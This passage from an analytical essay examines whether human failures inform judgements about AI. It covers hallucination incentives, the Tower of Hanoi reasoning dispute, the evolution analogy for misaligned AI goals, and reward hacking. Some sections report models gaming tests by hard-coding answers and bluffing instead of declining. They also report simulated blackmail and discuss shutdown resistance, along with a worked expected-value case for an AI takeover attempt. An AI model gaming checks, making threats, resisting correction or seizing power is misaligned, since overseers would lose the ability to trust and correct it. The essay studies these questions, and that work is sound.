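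Live in the Future calls this outcome "structurally inevitable", but one of the models in the SimpleQA results declined about half of the questions, which suggests otherwise. GPT-5.5's combination of record accuracy and frequent bluffing is what we would expect if developers were optimizing for accuracy scores, but it doesn't prove that they were. In the version of their paper published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument that such scoring rewards unwarranted guessing. Their proof shows that guessing is the best strategy under this scoring. Measuring how much hallucination the scoring causes would require training the same model under different scoring rules and comparing the results.

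### What the human case can add

The premises of these proofs fit people to different degrees. Any person or machine that has to answer Lucas's question yes or no will be wrong. A person who has never heard a stranger's birthday lacks the same fact as the model, but nobody trained her to state birthdays as often as they appear in print. The calibration bound therefore doesn't apply to her, and she will usually say that she doesn't know.

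Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students, who guess on an exam when a blank answer earns nothing. If the comparison is right, humans and models share this failure because the marking scheme rewards guessing in both cases, and examiners can change the scheme. Some national exams in India deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

When a proof covers every system, we don't need the human case as evidence. Finding a thousand people who would fail on the checker's spoiler doesn't make us more confident that the checker fails on it. People could matter only as a counterexample, which is why Lucas and Penrose tried to show that the limit doesn't apply to people. When a proof covers only some systems, human success is more informative than human failure. The librarian who says "I don't know" shows that a source of answers can be useful without satisfying the premises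 of the calibration bound.

Human practice can also show how to work within an unavoidable limit. Programmers have never had a perfect way to check whether a program will finish, so they stop any program that runs too long and accept that they will sometimes stop one that was about to finish. Mathematicians label a statement a conjecture until somebody proves it. Both practices depend on people accepting an incomplete answer, which they don't always do. Imamura cites experiments in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance, so a company whose model often says "I don't know" may lose those users to a competitor whose model guesses.

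## Disputes in which critics were told that humans fail too

Turing's remark that people are often wrong too was an early form of a reply that critics of AI still hear. A critic points to a mistake and concludes that the system lacks some ability, such as reasoning. Somebody answers that humans make the same mistake. In full, the reply is:

1. The critic claims that mistake X shows that a system lacks ability Y.
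2. People make mistake X.
3. People have ability Y.
4. So mistake X doesn't show that ability Y is missing.

Pointing out that humans fail too rebuts the claim that a failure alone proves an AI system lacks some ability, since people have the ability and still make the same mistake. It doesn't show that the system has the ability, and the critic may have other evidence that it doesn't. The system may also make the mistake too often for anyone to rely on it.

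A critic can also make the weaker claim that mistake X makes it more likely that a system lacks Y. Suppose a system with Y makes the mistake on 10 per cent of questions, and a system without Y on 80 per cent. The system without Y is then eight times as likely to make the mistake on a given question, even though people with Y sometimes make it too. To weaken this evidence, the defender needs to know how often people make the mistake on a comparable test.

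The third premise also needs support. We credit a tired pupil with knowing how to carry digits because she would stop making mistakes after a rest. A defender who wants the same credit for a machine should find an excuse that applies to it.

Rowe, in *Human cognition has the same limitations we criticise in LLMs*, extends the reply to a long list of complaints, such as that models lose track of long conversations and invent plausible details. People do both as well. Rowe is drawing an analogy and doesn't claim that brains work like language models. The resemblances are broad and don't show how often people or models fail, or why. For example, a person who forgets the start of a conversation no longer has it available, while a model may make mistakes even when the whole conversation is in its input.

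### Marcus, Alexander and the five-year-old

In 2022 Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had called the human mind a kluge, argued with the blogger Scott Alexander about OpenAI's GPT-3. Marcus and Ernest Davis had collected questions that GPT-3 answered badly. In one, a lawyer finds that his suit trousers are stained but his bathing suit is clean, and the model has him wear the bathing suit to court. Marcus concluded that such systems have no models of how the world works.

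Alexander took six questions that the original GPT-3 had failed and found that a newer version clearly got four of them right. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that fixing particular examples had not solved the general problem. He said the models still had trouble with physical, social and biological reasoning, and that he and Davis could easily find new failures.

Davis also noticed that Alexander's method was flawed because it retested only the questions the old version got wrong. If both versions got each question right half the time by chance, the new version would get about half of the old failures right, which would look like a jump from zero to 50 per cent even though neither version was better. When Davis compared the versions on the full set of questions, he found a smaller improvement, and the new version did worse on some questions.

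Marcus offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, the next model, he and Davis would find many reasoning failures. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. He and Marcus disagreed about whether the failures showed that something essential was missing, which the bet couldn't have tested.

In the same post, Alexander gave his version of the "humans fail too" reply. He had given Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. He then asked whether she had a model of the world.

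The question is a good one, but either answer raises difficulties. If she had one, then a fairly low score doesn't prove that a system has none. But this was one child, and similar scores don't mean similar mistakes. She may have missed some questions because she knew nothing about lawyers. If she didn't have one yet, her case supports a different argument, that a system may acquire an ability it now lacks. Alexander seems to have been more interested in this argument. He suggested that the brain begins by predicting simple patterns and builds up to more abstract ones, until some of them work like logic. A larger language model might do the same, though he was close to 50-50 on this. A growing child also gets years of practice with real objects, which GPT-3 never had.

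Alexander also used a second-hand account of the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, the man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he hadn't seen. The comparison with GPT-3 is odd, because the man was refusing to go beyond what he knew, whereas critics complained that GPT-3 would say almost anything.

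Another interview supports the reply better. Luria said there were no camels in Germany and asked whether a certain German city had any. The man thought a large city should have camels, and when Luria pressed him, he suggested that the place might be a village with no room for them. He failed the logic question, yet he was plainly using a model of the world, with camels, cities and villages in it. If the account is accurate, someone who had the ability failed a test of it.

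The rest of Alexander's evidence was slight. He cited an essay by Sarah Constantin for the claim that most adults make mistakes like GPT's unless they are concentrating. He also quoted an anonymous post about intelligence tests in prisons, and admitted that he couldn't verify who wrote it. None of this measured how often attentive adults fail on Marcus's questions. Alexander needed only one good example to refute the claim that mistakes *prove* the absence of a world model, but he needed much more to show that GPT-3's mistakes were no evidence at all.

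His argument about size didn't depend on human mistakes. GPT-3, with about 100 billion adjustable values, did noticeably better than GPT-2, which had about a billion. He guessed that the brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion, though he called the guess irresponsible. He thought it strange to conclude from two much smaller systems that the method could never work.

Alexander ended with five predictions:

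| Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% |
| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% |
| The first widely accepted AGI descends from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% |
| It also does so without the hand-built symbolic systems that Marcus favours | 66% |
| It needs no further paradigm shift at all, beyond additions such as sensors | 40% |

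All five are still formally open in October 2026. The first looks safe in substance because current models are far ahead of those of 2022, but settling it depends on what Marcus will admit. The second needs a direct comparison with children, because the standard Alexander suggested was beating a ten-year-old on questions of this kind. The other three can't be settled until most people agree that some system is AGI.

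### The Tower of Hanoi

The second dispute began in June 2025 with a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs, with discs stacked on the first in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

To move eight discs, the player moves the top seven to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the seven back on top of it. The player moves the seven in the same way, and so on down to a single disc. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Seven discs take 127, eight take 255 and twenty take over a million.

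Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved this puzzle nearly every time with five discs, less than 80 per cent of the time with seven, and almost never with eight. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. The researchers suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This is a claim that the failure is design-bound, since it is about current approaches.

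Critics soon replied that people fail at this too. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus otherwise welcomed the paper but called this its weakness. He accepted that many people make mistakes with eight discs, but gave no figures. A fair comparison would also have to match the conditions. A reader commenting on *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a critique of the paper by Lawrence Chan of the AI evaluation organisation METR, pointed out that children solve the puzzle with a real toy. They can see the discs and try again, while the models had to write out a complete list of moves without a mistake.

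Iman Mirzadeh, who led the Apple research with Parshin Shojaee, told Marcus that the reply missed the point. He said the researchers were arguing from how the models went about the puzzle, not claiming that models are unintelligent because they have limits and humans don't. In one experiment, the prompt included the full method, so the models only had to follow it, but they still collapsed at about the same point.

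This is a better argument than one from the collapse alone, and other details support it. If a model made random slips at a constant rate, its success would decline gradually. A model that completes 127 moves 80 per cent of the time should complete 255, roughly twice as many, about 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), but Claude almost never did.

The first 127 moves of the eight-disc solution are the same as solving the seven-disc puzzle with a different target peg. Shojaee and colleagues report that models given eight discs typically made their first mistake around move 40, so they failed during a smaller puzzle that Claude, at least, could often solve when given only seven discs. We wouldn't expect this from a system that had grasped the method and applied it consistently.

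Mirzadeh is right that human failure at the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi doesn't answer his argument, but it would be more convincing with human data. People who know the method might also become careless when they see a taller stack, and the researchers didn't test any people. If people failed in the same pattern under the same conditions, that might answer his argument.

### Reliability and the memory excuse

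One of Marcus's two answers was that machines ought to be more reliable than people. We invented calculators to avoid human errors, so nobody would excuse one for failing to carry a digit. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus complains of a "bait and switch", in which companies promise an AGI that will transform the world and then ask for credit because people make mistakes too.

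That complaint about the promises is fair, but it concerns what models are good for rather than whether they can reason. Marcus wants an AGI that combines human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and a model that fails at eight discs doesn't meet that standard. Another reader of Chan's post objected that people wouldn't count as generally intelligent by it either. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, considered the question of AGI irrelevant. He already found the models useful, whether or not they could solve the puzzle.

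Marcus's other answer was that people often fail for lack of memory, and that a model with gigabytes of memory "shouldn't have the same excuse". If he is right, the models must fail for some other reason, and we can learn little about them from the human failure. But most of those gigabytes hold what the model learned in training. To follow the puzzle, it has to work out where the discs are from the moves it has written so far. In experiments with long lists of updates, Wang and Sun found that models often report outdated values even when the latest ones are in front of them. A disc's position is also a value that keeps changing, so models may have an excuse of their own, though not a lack of memory in Marcus's sense. One way to test this is to give the model only the current position and ask for the next few moves.

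### Output limits

The most widely shared rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argued instead that the models had reached a fixed limit on how many tokens, or short pieces of text, they could produce. The first version's abstract, which *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* preserves, said that the Hanoi tests "systematically exceed" those limits at the points where the models failed. The revised version said only that the tests "risk exceeding" them.

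The arithmetic doesn't support the stronger claim. At about ten tokens per move, the final list for eight discs needs about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000, enough for about 12 discs. The revised version concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models had chosen to stop early. Some models write that they are stopping to avoid a long answer. But stopping early would leave a correct, unfinished list, whereas these models made illegal or wrong moves.

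Lawsen later said the paper began as a joke. The AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing, and according to The Decoder, Lawsen was surprised that so many people took it seriously. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him calling it "obvious satire" but notes that it contained real objections.

One of these concerned River Crossing, another of the Apple puzzles, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving those cases. This was a fault in the test, and a human comparison would not have helped, since humans would have failed too. They removed those cases but pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle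 takes only 11 moves to solve.

Two replications distinguished between some of these explanations. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No model reached the limit, so running out of tokens was not the main cause of failure.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. This kept each answer short and removed most of the outdated positions, but the model still failed consistently at about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving discs back and forth endlessly. These results suggest that neither the lack of space nor the outdated positions fully explains the failures, although the researchers tested only one model, with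 ten trials per setting.

The same model did very well on solvable versions of River Crossing. With a boat that held four, it reliably moved 100 pairs across, which can take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model, and "fails at long tasks" is too broad a description of its failure on the disc puzzle.

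### A million moves without an error

Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system of language models had solved the puzzle with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 required moves correctly. Small models that don't reason at length were good enough.

The system asks for only one move at a time, and each request contains just the information needed for that move. It throws away any answer that is badly formatted, since such answers are more likely to be wrong. It then asks again and again until one move is a set number of votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p*, there is one competing wrong answer, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, then:

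chance that the right move wins = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)ᵏ)

For a model that gets 99 per cent of single moves right, the formula gives these results for 20 discs:

| Lead needed | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

Voting helps only if the right move is the model's most common answer. If the model is right 40 per cent of the time and makes the same mistake the rest of the time, requiring a lead of four votes reduces its chance of being right to about 16 per cent. Somebody also has to split the task into steps first, which Meyerson and colleagues assume has been done.

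Even so, the result shows that systems built from language models could avoid the collapse at eight discs. The collapse depended on one model producing a long sequence without checks. People also rely partly on checklists and colleagues to be reliable on long tasks, so comparing an unaided model with a person at work can be unfair in the same way as comparing an unaided person with a computer.

People already disagreed about whether the outside help should count. Lawsen had asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge a language model without the tools that normally come with it. Marcus compared using such tools to using software in a calculus exam, where the teacher already has the answers and wants to know what the student understands. He also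 took the programs as support for his view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods.

Both positions are reasonable because they are about different systems. A company that needs the moves can use the program, but a researcher studying what the network does by itself can't learn much from a program that the network may have memorised. The million-move run is somewhat more informative, since a language model chose each move, but it tests the ability to carry out a procedure more than the ability to discover one.

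### Failures that disappeared in later models

Marcus's claim that the general problem remains after each fix is partly a prediction about later models. If human failures were a good guide to which AI failures will last, the failures that AI shares with humans should persist and the others should disappear.

People and language models can both fail trick questions. If a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, how much is the ball? Many people say 10p, but then the bat alone would cost £1.10. The right answer is 5p. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) gave language models questions that invite a quick, intuitive mistake. The mistakes became more common as the models grew larger, then mostly disappeared in ChatGPT.

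Someone who had studied only the earlier models might have concluded, as Feynman did about EURISKO, that the weakness came with intelligence. A very weak model may not understand a question well enough to produce the tempting wrong answer, so the mistake can become more common at first as models improve. Although the mistake remains common in humans, it evidently wasn't permanent in machines, since developers have largely removed it.

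ARC-AGI-3 is a later test from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the coloured-grid puzzles that LeGris and colleagues used. Humans can solve its puzzles, so nobody could defend an AI that failed them by replying that humans fail too. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent. In September, ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7 per cent on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. In March, a critic had about as strong a case that AI lacked an ability as this kind of evidence can provide, but most of the gap between AI and humans closed within six months.

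These two examples show that failures of both kinds can disappear, but not which kind disappears more often, because the examples are well known partly for having changed so much. Chan places the Apple paper in 60 years of claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks, many of which rested on small test problems that the networks of the time couldn't solve. That history is a reason to distrust the step from "current models fail" to "such models must fail", whether or not people fail too.

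A bigger model's better performance doesn't entirely refute Marcus. He points out that the model may have really improved, or its developers may have trained it on that type of problem, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Either would show that the particular failure was avoidable, but only real improvement would help with what he calls the general problem, which is handling unfamiliar problems. To measure that improvement, researchers would have to keep writing new questions of the same kinds and give them to each new model and to a group of people before any developer could train on them.

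## Arguments from evolution and human institutions to AI goals

A model that solves every puzzle could still pursue something its developers never wanted. A well-known argument that this will happen is based on a comparison between AI training and human evolution, rather than on tests of models. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, yet it produced people who use contraception. Proponents conclude that a company that trains a system for one goal may likewise get a system with other goals.

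People who use contraception are usually doing what they intend, so the failure, if there is one, lies in the evolutionary process that shaped them. The argument from evolution to AI goals therefore depends on how closely that process resembles the training of an AI system.

### What makes an analogy strong

The philosopher Thomas Reid thought that Mars might support life because it resembles the Earth in, for example, orbiting the Sun and turning on an axis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* uses his argument to explain the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between horizontal and vertical relations. *Horizontal* relations are the similarities between the two cases. *Vertical* relations hold within one case, such as any causal link between turning on an axis and supporting life. Hesse held that a good analogy in science needs causal vertical relations,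 so Reid's similarities matter only if they help to make the Earth habitable.

Judging an analogy only by the number of similarities can mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. The analogy supports life on Mars 3.5 billion years ago more strongly than life there today, even though the planet was warmer then and so less like Antarctica, because cold makes life harder.

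According to the philosopher Paul Bartha, someone who argues from an analogy must state how, in the familiar case, the known similarities are linked to the feature they want to infer. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the new case, with no critical difference between the two cases.

Even a good analogy may show only that an idea is worth investigating. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity. He knew that metal points attracted the laboratory kind, and concluded that somebody should test whether they attracted lightning too. The philosopher John Norton denies that any general rule exists for arguing from analogy. In his view, each argument depends on particular facts about the two cases, so we could judge the evolution argument only by looking at how selection and training work.

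### From evolution to AI training

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the argument much of its present vocabulary. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is one, because it searches for parameter values for a network that score well. The resulting network might also be an optimiser, for instance if it compares plans before acting. They call the training algorithm the *base optimiser* and such a network a *mesa-optimiser*.

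A trained system can have a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Suppose developers reward a system for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. The goals "reach the door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system with the second goal would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door.

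Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a base optimiser and human brains as mesa-optimisers. Plants follow evolved rules without aiming at anything, but people make plans, and hardly anyone plans to make their genes more common. In a footnote, they warn that the comparison probably won't survive close scrutiny and call it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". One case is enough to show that selection for one thing can produce a planner that wants another, but not how often this happens.

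Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, puts more weight on the comparison. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he argues that abilities carry over to new situations better than goals do. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have reasoned about genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes they and their relatives pass on. Their descendants can, but instead of adopting fitness as their aim, they invented condoms and went on enjoying good food.

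Soares argues that many kinds of task require the same methods of accurate thinking, so a system trained on some of them can become good at others, but that nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its developers prefer. A company might train a system to accept being shut down and to answer moral questions well, and then find that it stops behaving this way when its abilities suddenly improve. Soares calls this sudden improvement the "sharp left turn".

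To meet Bartha's first requirement, we can state the link in the human case as follows:

1. Selection acted on behaviour and its results, whatever the motive.
2. In the ancestral environment, several different motives led to the favoured behaviour.
3. People acquired some of those motives, such as hunger and sexual desire, but not the aim of spreading their genes.
4. New abilities and inventions let people satisfy these motives without reproducing.

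Much of AI training also scores behaviour regardless of motive. Whether the other steps have counterparts in AI depends on the data, the rewards and what the system can do after training.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, reaches a much stronger conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reconstructs its central argument roughly like this:

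1. Current methods will produce systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What such a system wants most is a world that people would consider almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent system could take over the world and get what it wants.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with these methods, that is the world we will get.

The evolution analogy mainly supports the first premise. It supports the second less because humans, who number more than eight billion, have not yet made a world that is worthless by the standard of genetic fitness.

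### Learning within a lifetime

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner think AI training is better compared to what one person learns in a lifetime than to evolution. Selection slowly changed the genes that build the brain and determine what feels rewarding. Each brain then learned from its own experience. A training run is more like this learning than like selection, because it adjusts one learner directly.

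Yudkowsky has used ice cream as an example of a goal going wrong. Selection gave people a taste for sugar and fat when both were scarce, and now they seek out a food their ancestors never encountered. Pope replies that someone eats ice cream, enjoys it and becomes more likely to eat it again, as we should expect from reward. People alive today are new learners who form their tastes in the modern environment, from different experiences than their ancestors had. The human case is therefore not an example of what Soares fears, in which a system learns under one set of conditions and then pursues the wrong thing under another.

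This seems right about individual people, and it is a serious problem for the fourth step of the link. But developers still face a similar difficulty. If their rewards favour something they don't want, the system will learn to pursue it, as people learn to pursue ice cream. Pope's remedy is to avoid rewarding bad actions. Defenders of the evolution argument answer that developers would then have to recognise every bad action, including in situations they didn't foresee. In that respect developers are in much the same position as natural selection, though they can watch a system and correct its rewards far faster.

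Soares also treats the sudden rise of humans as evidence that AI abilities will jump. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope argues that human progress accelerated when people found ways to pass on more of their knowledge. Brains did vastly more learning than natural selection did, but each brain soon died and most of its knowledge was lost. AI developers don't waste learning like this, because they already put most of their effort into training one large model. If Pope is right, this is a critical difference between human evolution and AI training, which Bartha's second requirement rules out.

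Soares had encountered a similar objection, that culture explains the rise of humans and that AI can't rise the same way because we already have culture. He declined to argue the point further in that essay, saying only that refusing to believe in a hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it, which may be true but doesn't answer the objection.

AI training also differs critically from a human lifetime because a language model doesn't inherit a human brain or human feelings of reward. Most children who grow up with kind parents turn out reasonably kind, but they inherit both, so how they turn out is weak evidence of what the same lessons would do to a model.

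A commenter on Soares' essay asked whether raising a child counts as a real example of developing intelligence. The commenter also pointed out that any successful method of giving an AI the right goals will exploit some difference between AI training and evolution. Citing evolution without examining the differences therefore can't separate good methods from bad ones.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals for people to depart from. This alone does not defeat the argument, which can be restated in terms of what selection favoured. The essay's more damaging objection is that we need the analogy less now that researchers can train a system and see how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. The essay holds that even weak evidence of this kind is much better than a comparison with evolution.

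Soares would not accept much of this evidence. He said in advance that good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him, because he expects them from any system that hasn't yet made the sharp left turn. He named some things that might change his mind, including a technical understanding of intelligence and certain levels of ability reached without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't specify the levels. He admitted this was inconvenient, since his view implies that most of the early warning evidence is already in. His position could still be true, but if tests on today's models count for so little, the case for it depends more on the analogy, and the differences Pope describes matter more.

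### Having the concept, and being good enough

Carlsmith finds another critical difference in the third step. Selection could not have made our ancestors aim at genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept until recently. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness mean during pretraining, before post-training shapes its behavior, so the intended goals are at least available for post-training to use.

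The proponents can answer that people now understand genetic fitness and still don't care about it. Carlsmith agrees that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. But people learned about fitness long after selection had shaped their motives, whereas models learn human concepts early. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, which an experiment could address. Researchers could pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on text with almost no discussion of honesty, then reward both for honest answers and compare them in unfamiliar situations. If the model that already had the concept remained honest more often, that would support Carlsmith's point.

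Carlsmith also complains that people who worry about alignment often use evidence unevenly. They counted the bizarre behaviour of Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't count the rarity of such incidents as a sign that it is easier. He still thinks it plausible that current models have strange motives and that stronger ones will too, and mainly disputes how much follows from this.

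Carlsmith accepts that imperfect motives would be disastrous in a system that people trusted to shape the whole future without correction. But he argues that developers only need systems that follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, in the situations those systems actually encounter. He compares this to image classifiers, which may be reliable enough to use even though altered pictures can fool them in ways that wouldn't fool a person.

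Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, in which case it will always have a use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that a system may have a reason to want power and still not seize it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system values a successful takeover at 10 and a failed one at −5. With a 30 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5, or −0.5, so the system would not try. With a 90 per cent chance, the attempt is worth 8.5, and the system would try unless its aversion to the act itself outweighed that value.

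This reply therefore works best for systems of moderate ability, which are the ones Carlsmith cares about most, because he hopes that they can help to make their successors safe. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives. (He was about to join Anthropic when he published the essay, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.)

According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a system that accepts correction is the better target for now, but expect attempts to build one to fail. Almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, so training it to accept shutdown conflicts with its other goals. Soares expects a capable planner to override such training. Carlsmith concedes that a system might obey every prohibition literally and still find a harmful route that none of them covers. Whether developers can prevent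 this is an open question, and human evolution can't settle it, because people weren't selected to accept correction.

### Reward hacking and human targets

Hubinger and colleagues separate two ways in which training can produce the wrong goal. The developers' measure may fail to capture what they want, or the system may acquire a goal that differs from the measure. Closing the first gap is the *outer alignment* problem, and closing the second is the *inner alignment* problem. The evolution argument concerns the second gap, while reward hacking usually comes from the first. Someone who uses contraception does badly by natural selection's measure, whereas a system that hacks its reward does very well by its developers' measure. Evidence for one kind of failure is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

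Reward hacking has a closer human parallel in the gaming of targets. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when officials use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The social scientist Donald Campbell argued that such targets also distort the activity they are meant to monitor. If a government judges schools by exam results, a school can raise its results by teaching better, but also by drilling pupils in likely questions or discouraging weak pupils from taking the exam.

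AI developers reported something similar in 2025. Models that had learned programming through automatic tests sometimes passed the tests without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected answers directly into the code.

It is tempting to say that the same thing happened in both cases, because someone optimised an imperfect measure. But an imperfect measure is not enough to cause this. Suppose a system produces many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The score is the answer's real quality plus a random error, and both vary along a bell curve by the same amount. Now suppose instead that one answer in every 1,000 is an exploit, which outscores every honest answer but is only of average quality. The table gives the expected quality of the chosen answer, in standard deviations above average:

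| Answers compared | Without exploits | With exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Even though half of the variation in the scores is error, a longer search keeps improving the result unless there are exploits, in which case it helps at first and then ruins the result. The common cause would therefore have to be more specific, namely that some available option scores well without being good and the search is thorough enough to find it. The calculation is the same whether a head teacher, a company or a training algorithm does the searching.

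If this cause explains both the human and the AI cases, gaming should become more common in people and machines as the pressure to score well increases, and rarer when someone closes the gap in the measure. It should also appear in systems that could not have learned it from people, as it did in Lenat's program, where a rule claimed credit for other rules' discoveries. Language models could have learned it from people, since their training text contains plenty of advice on how to cheat. But Shapira and colleagues' experiment fits the first prediction, because a longer search for high-scoring answers produced more flattery where the reward favoured it.

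Failures that share a cause at this level can still have different mechanisms. A head teacher who games exams usually does so knowing what they are for, whereas Lenat's rule had no such knowledge. This difference affects which remedies work, because the threat of dismissal may restrain a head teacher, while a simple training algorithm responds only to changes in the score or in the available options.

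Language models may fall somewhere in between. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* calls reward-seeking, or something close to it, the most notable candidate for an unintended AI motive, and says that signs of it have already appeared. A model with this motive would want the high score itself. That would surprise anyone relying on the evolution argument, because people did not come to want genetic fitness. Carlsmith notes that this motive also fits poorly with the picture of a system driven by many unrelated desires.

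The same essay suggests that developers could easily satisfy such a motive. If a model wants a high mark from a grader, they can arrange it without giving the model any more power. They would do this only as long as nobody catches the model behaving dangerously, and only if it doesn't make the model less useful or more ambitious. This would help only with a motive that has a limit. A model that wanted ever higher scores, or wanted to make sure that nobody could ever lower them, would be much harder to satisfy.

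Reward hacking is close to unavoidable if the measure is fixed, exploits are within reach, the search is thorough and nothing else checks the result. People can change each of these conditions. Examiners write new questions every year, and auditors look at records that a target doesn't cover. These practices don't make the measure perfect, but they make exploits harder to find or less rewarding. Where nobody can define a good result exactly, some exploits will probably always remain, and a developer may need to limit how strongly training optimizes the measure.

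### What "structural" means for threats and deception

Models might also learn to threaten and deceive from human writing, even if the reward has no fault. Sornette and colleagues interpret the simulated cases of blackmail this way, using the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory of four basic kinds of relationship: sharing within a group, authority, balanced exchange such as taking turns, and pricing. Blackmail combines the power to impose terms, as in authority, with a price for silence. Sornette and colleagues place it on a continuum with ultimatums, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts from a monopoly. A model trained on writing about all of these may produce a threat when a scenario gives it damaging information about someone and a reason to use it.

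The paper's title says that alignment failure is "structural", which could mean inherited or unavoidable. Most of the argument supports "inherited", since it traces the behaviour to patterns in human text. But some of it suggests that different systems might converge on the same behaviour independently. Sornette and colleagues say that the four kinds of relationship also emerge from a mathematical model of repeated interaction, and they describe coercion as an equilibrium strategy between unequal parties. If that is right, systems never trained on human writing might still learn to make threats wherever threats work.

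The mathematical result gives less support to this than it seems to. It concerns the four basic relationships, and Sornette and colleagues describe blackmail as an unstable and usually short-lived mixture of two of them, so a tendency to settle into stable relationships doesn't explain it. The claim about equilibrium strategies is more relevant, but it depends on what the parties stand to gain or lose, which institutions can change.

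They call the hope of eliminating the behaviour completely "largely illusory" because they think suppression will always be fragile and depend on the context. They explicitly do not claim that suppression is impossible in principle. As an illustration, they note that the front part of the human brain can restrain impulses but often fails under stress or time pressure. They add that they are not claiming that models behave like people. By Bartha's standard the comparison is weak evidence about models, because they don't show that anything in a model corresponds to human impulses or to the effect of stress on self-control.

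Another difficulty is that knowing about coercion is different from using it. Sornette and colleagues argue that removing the pattern would distort a model's understanding of society. This is plausible, since a model that didn't understand blackmail could hardly advise a victim or help with a crime novel. But the failure at issue is making threats, and most people know how blackmail works without ever attempting it. Sornette and colleagues also accept that a model which can represent such strategies won't always act on them. Their argument therefore supports the claim that models inherit this knowledge and can't easily lose it, but it is considerably weaker support for the claim that coercive behaviour must follow.

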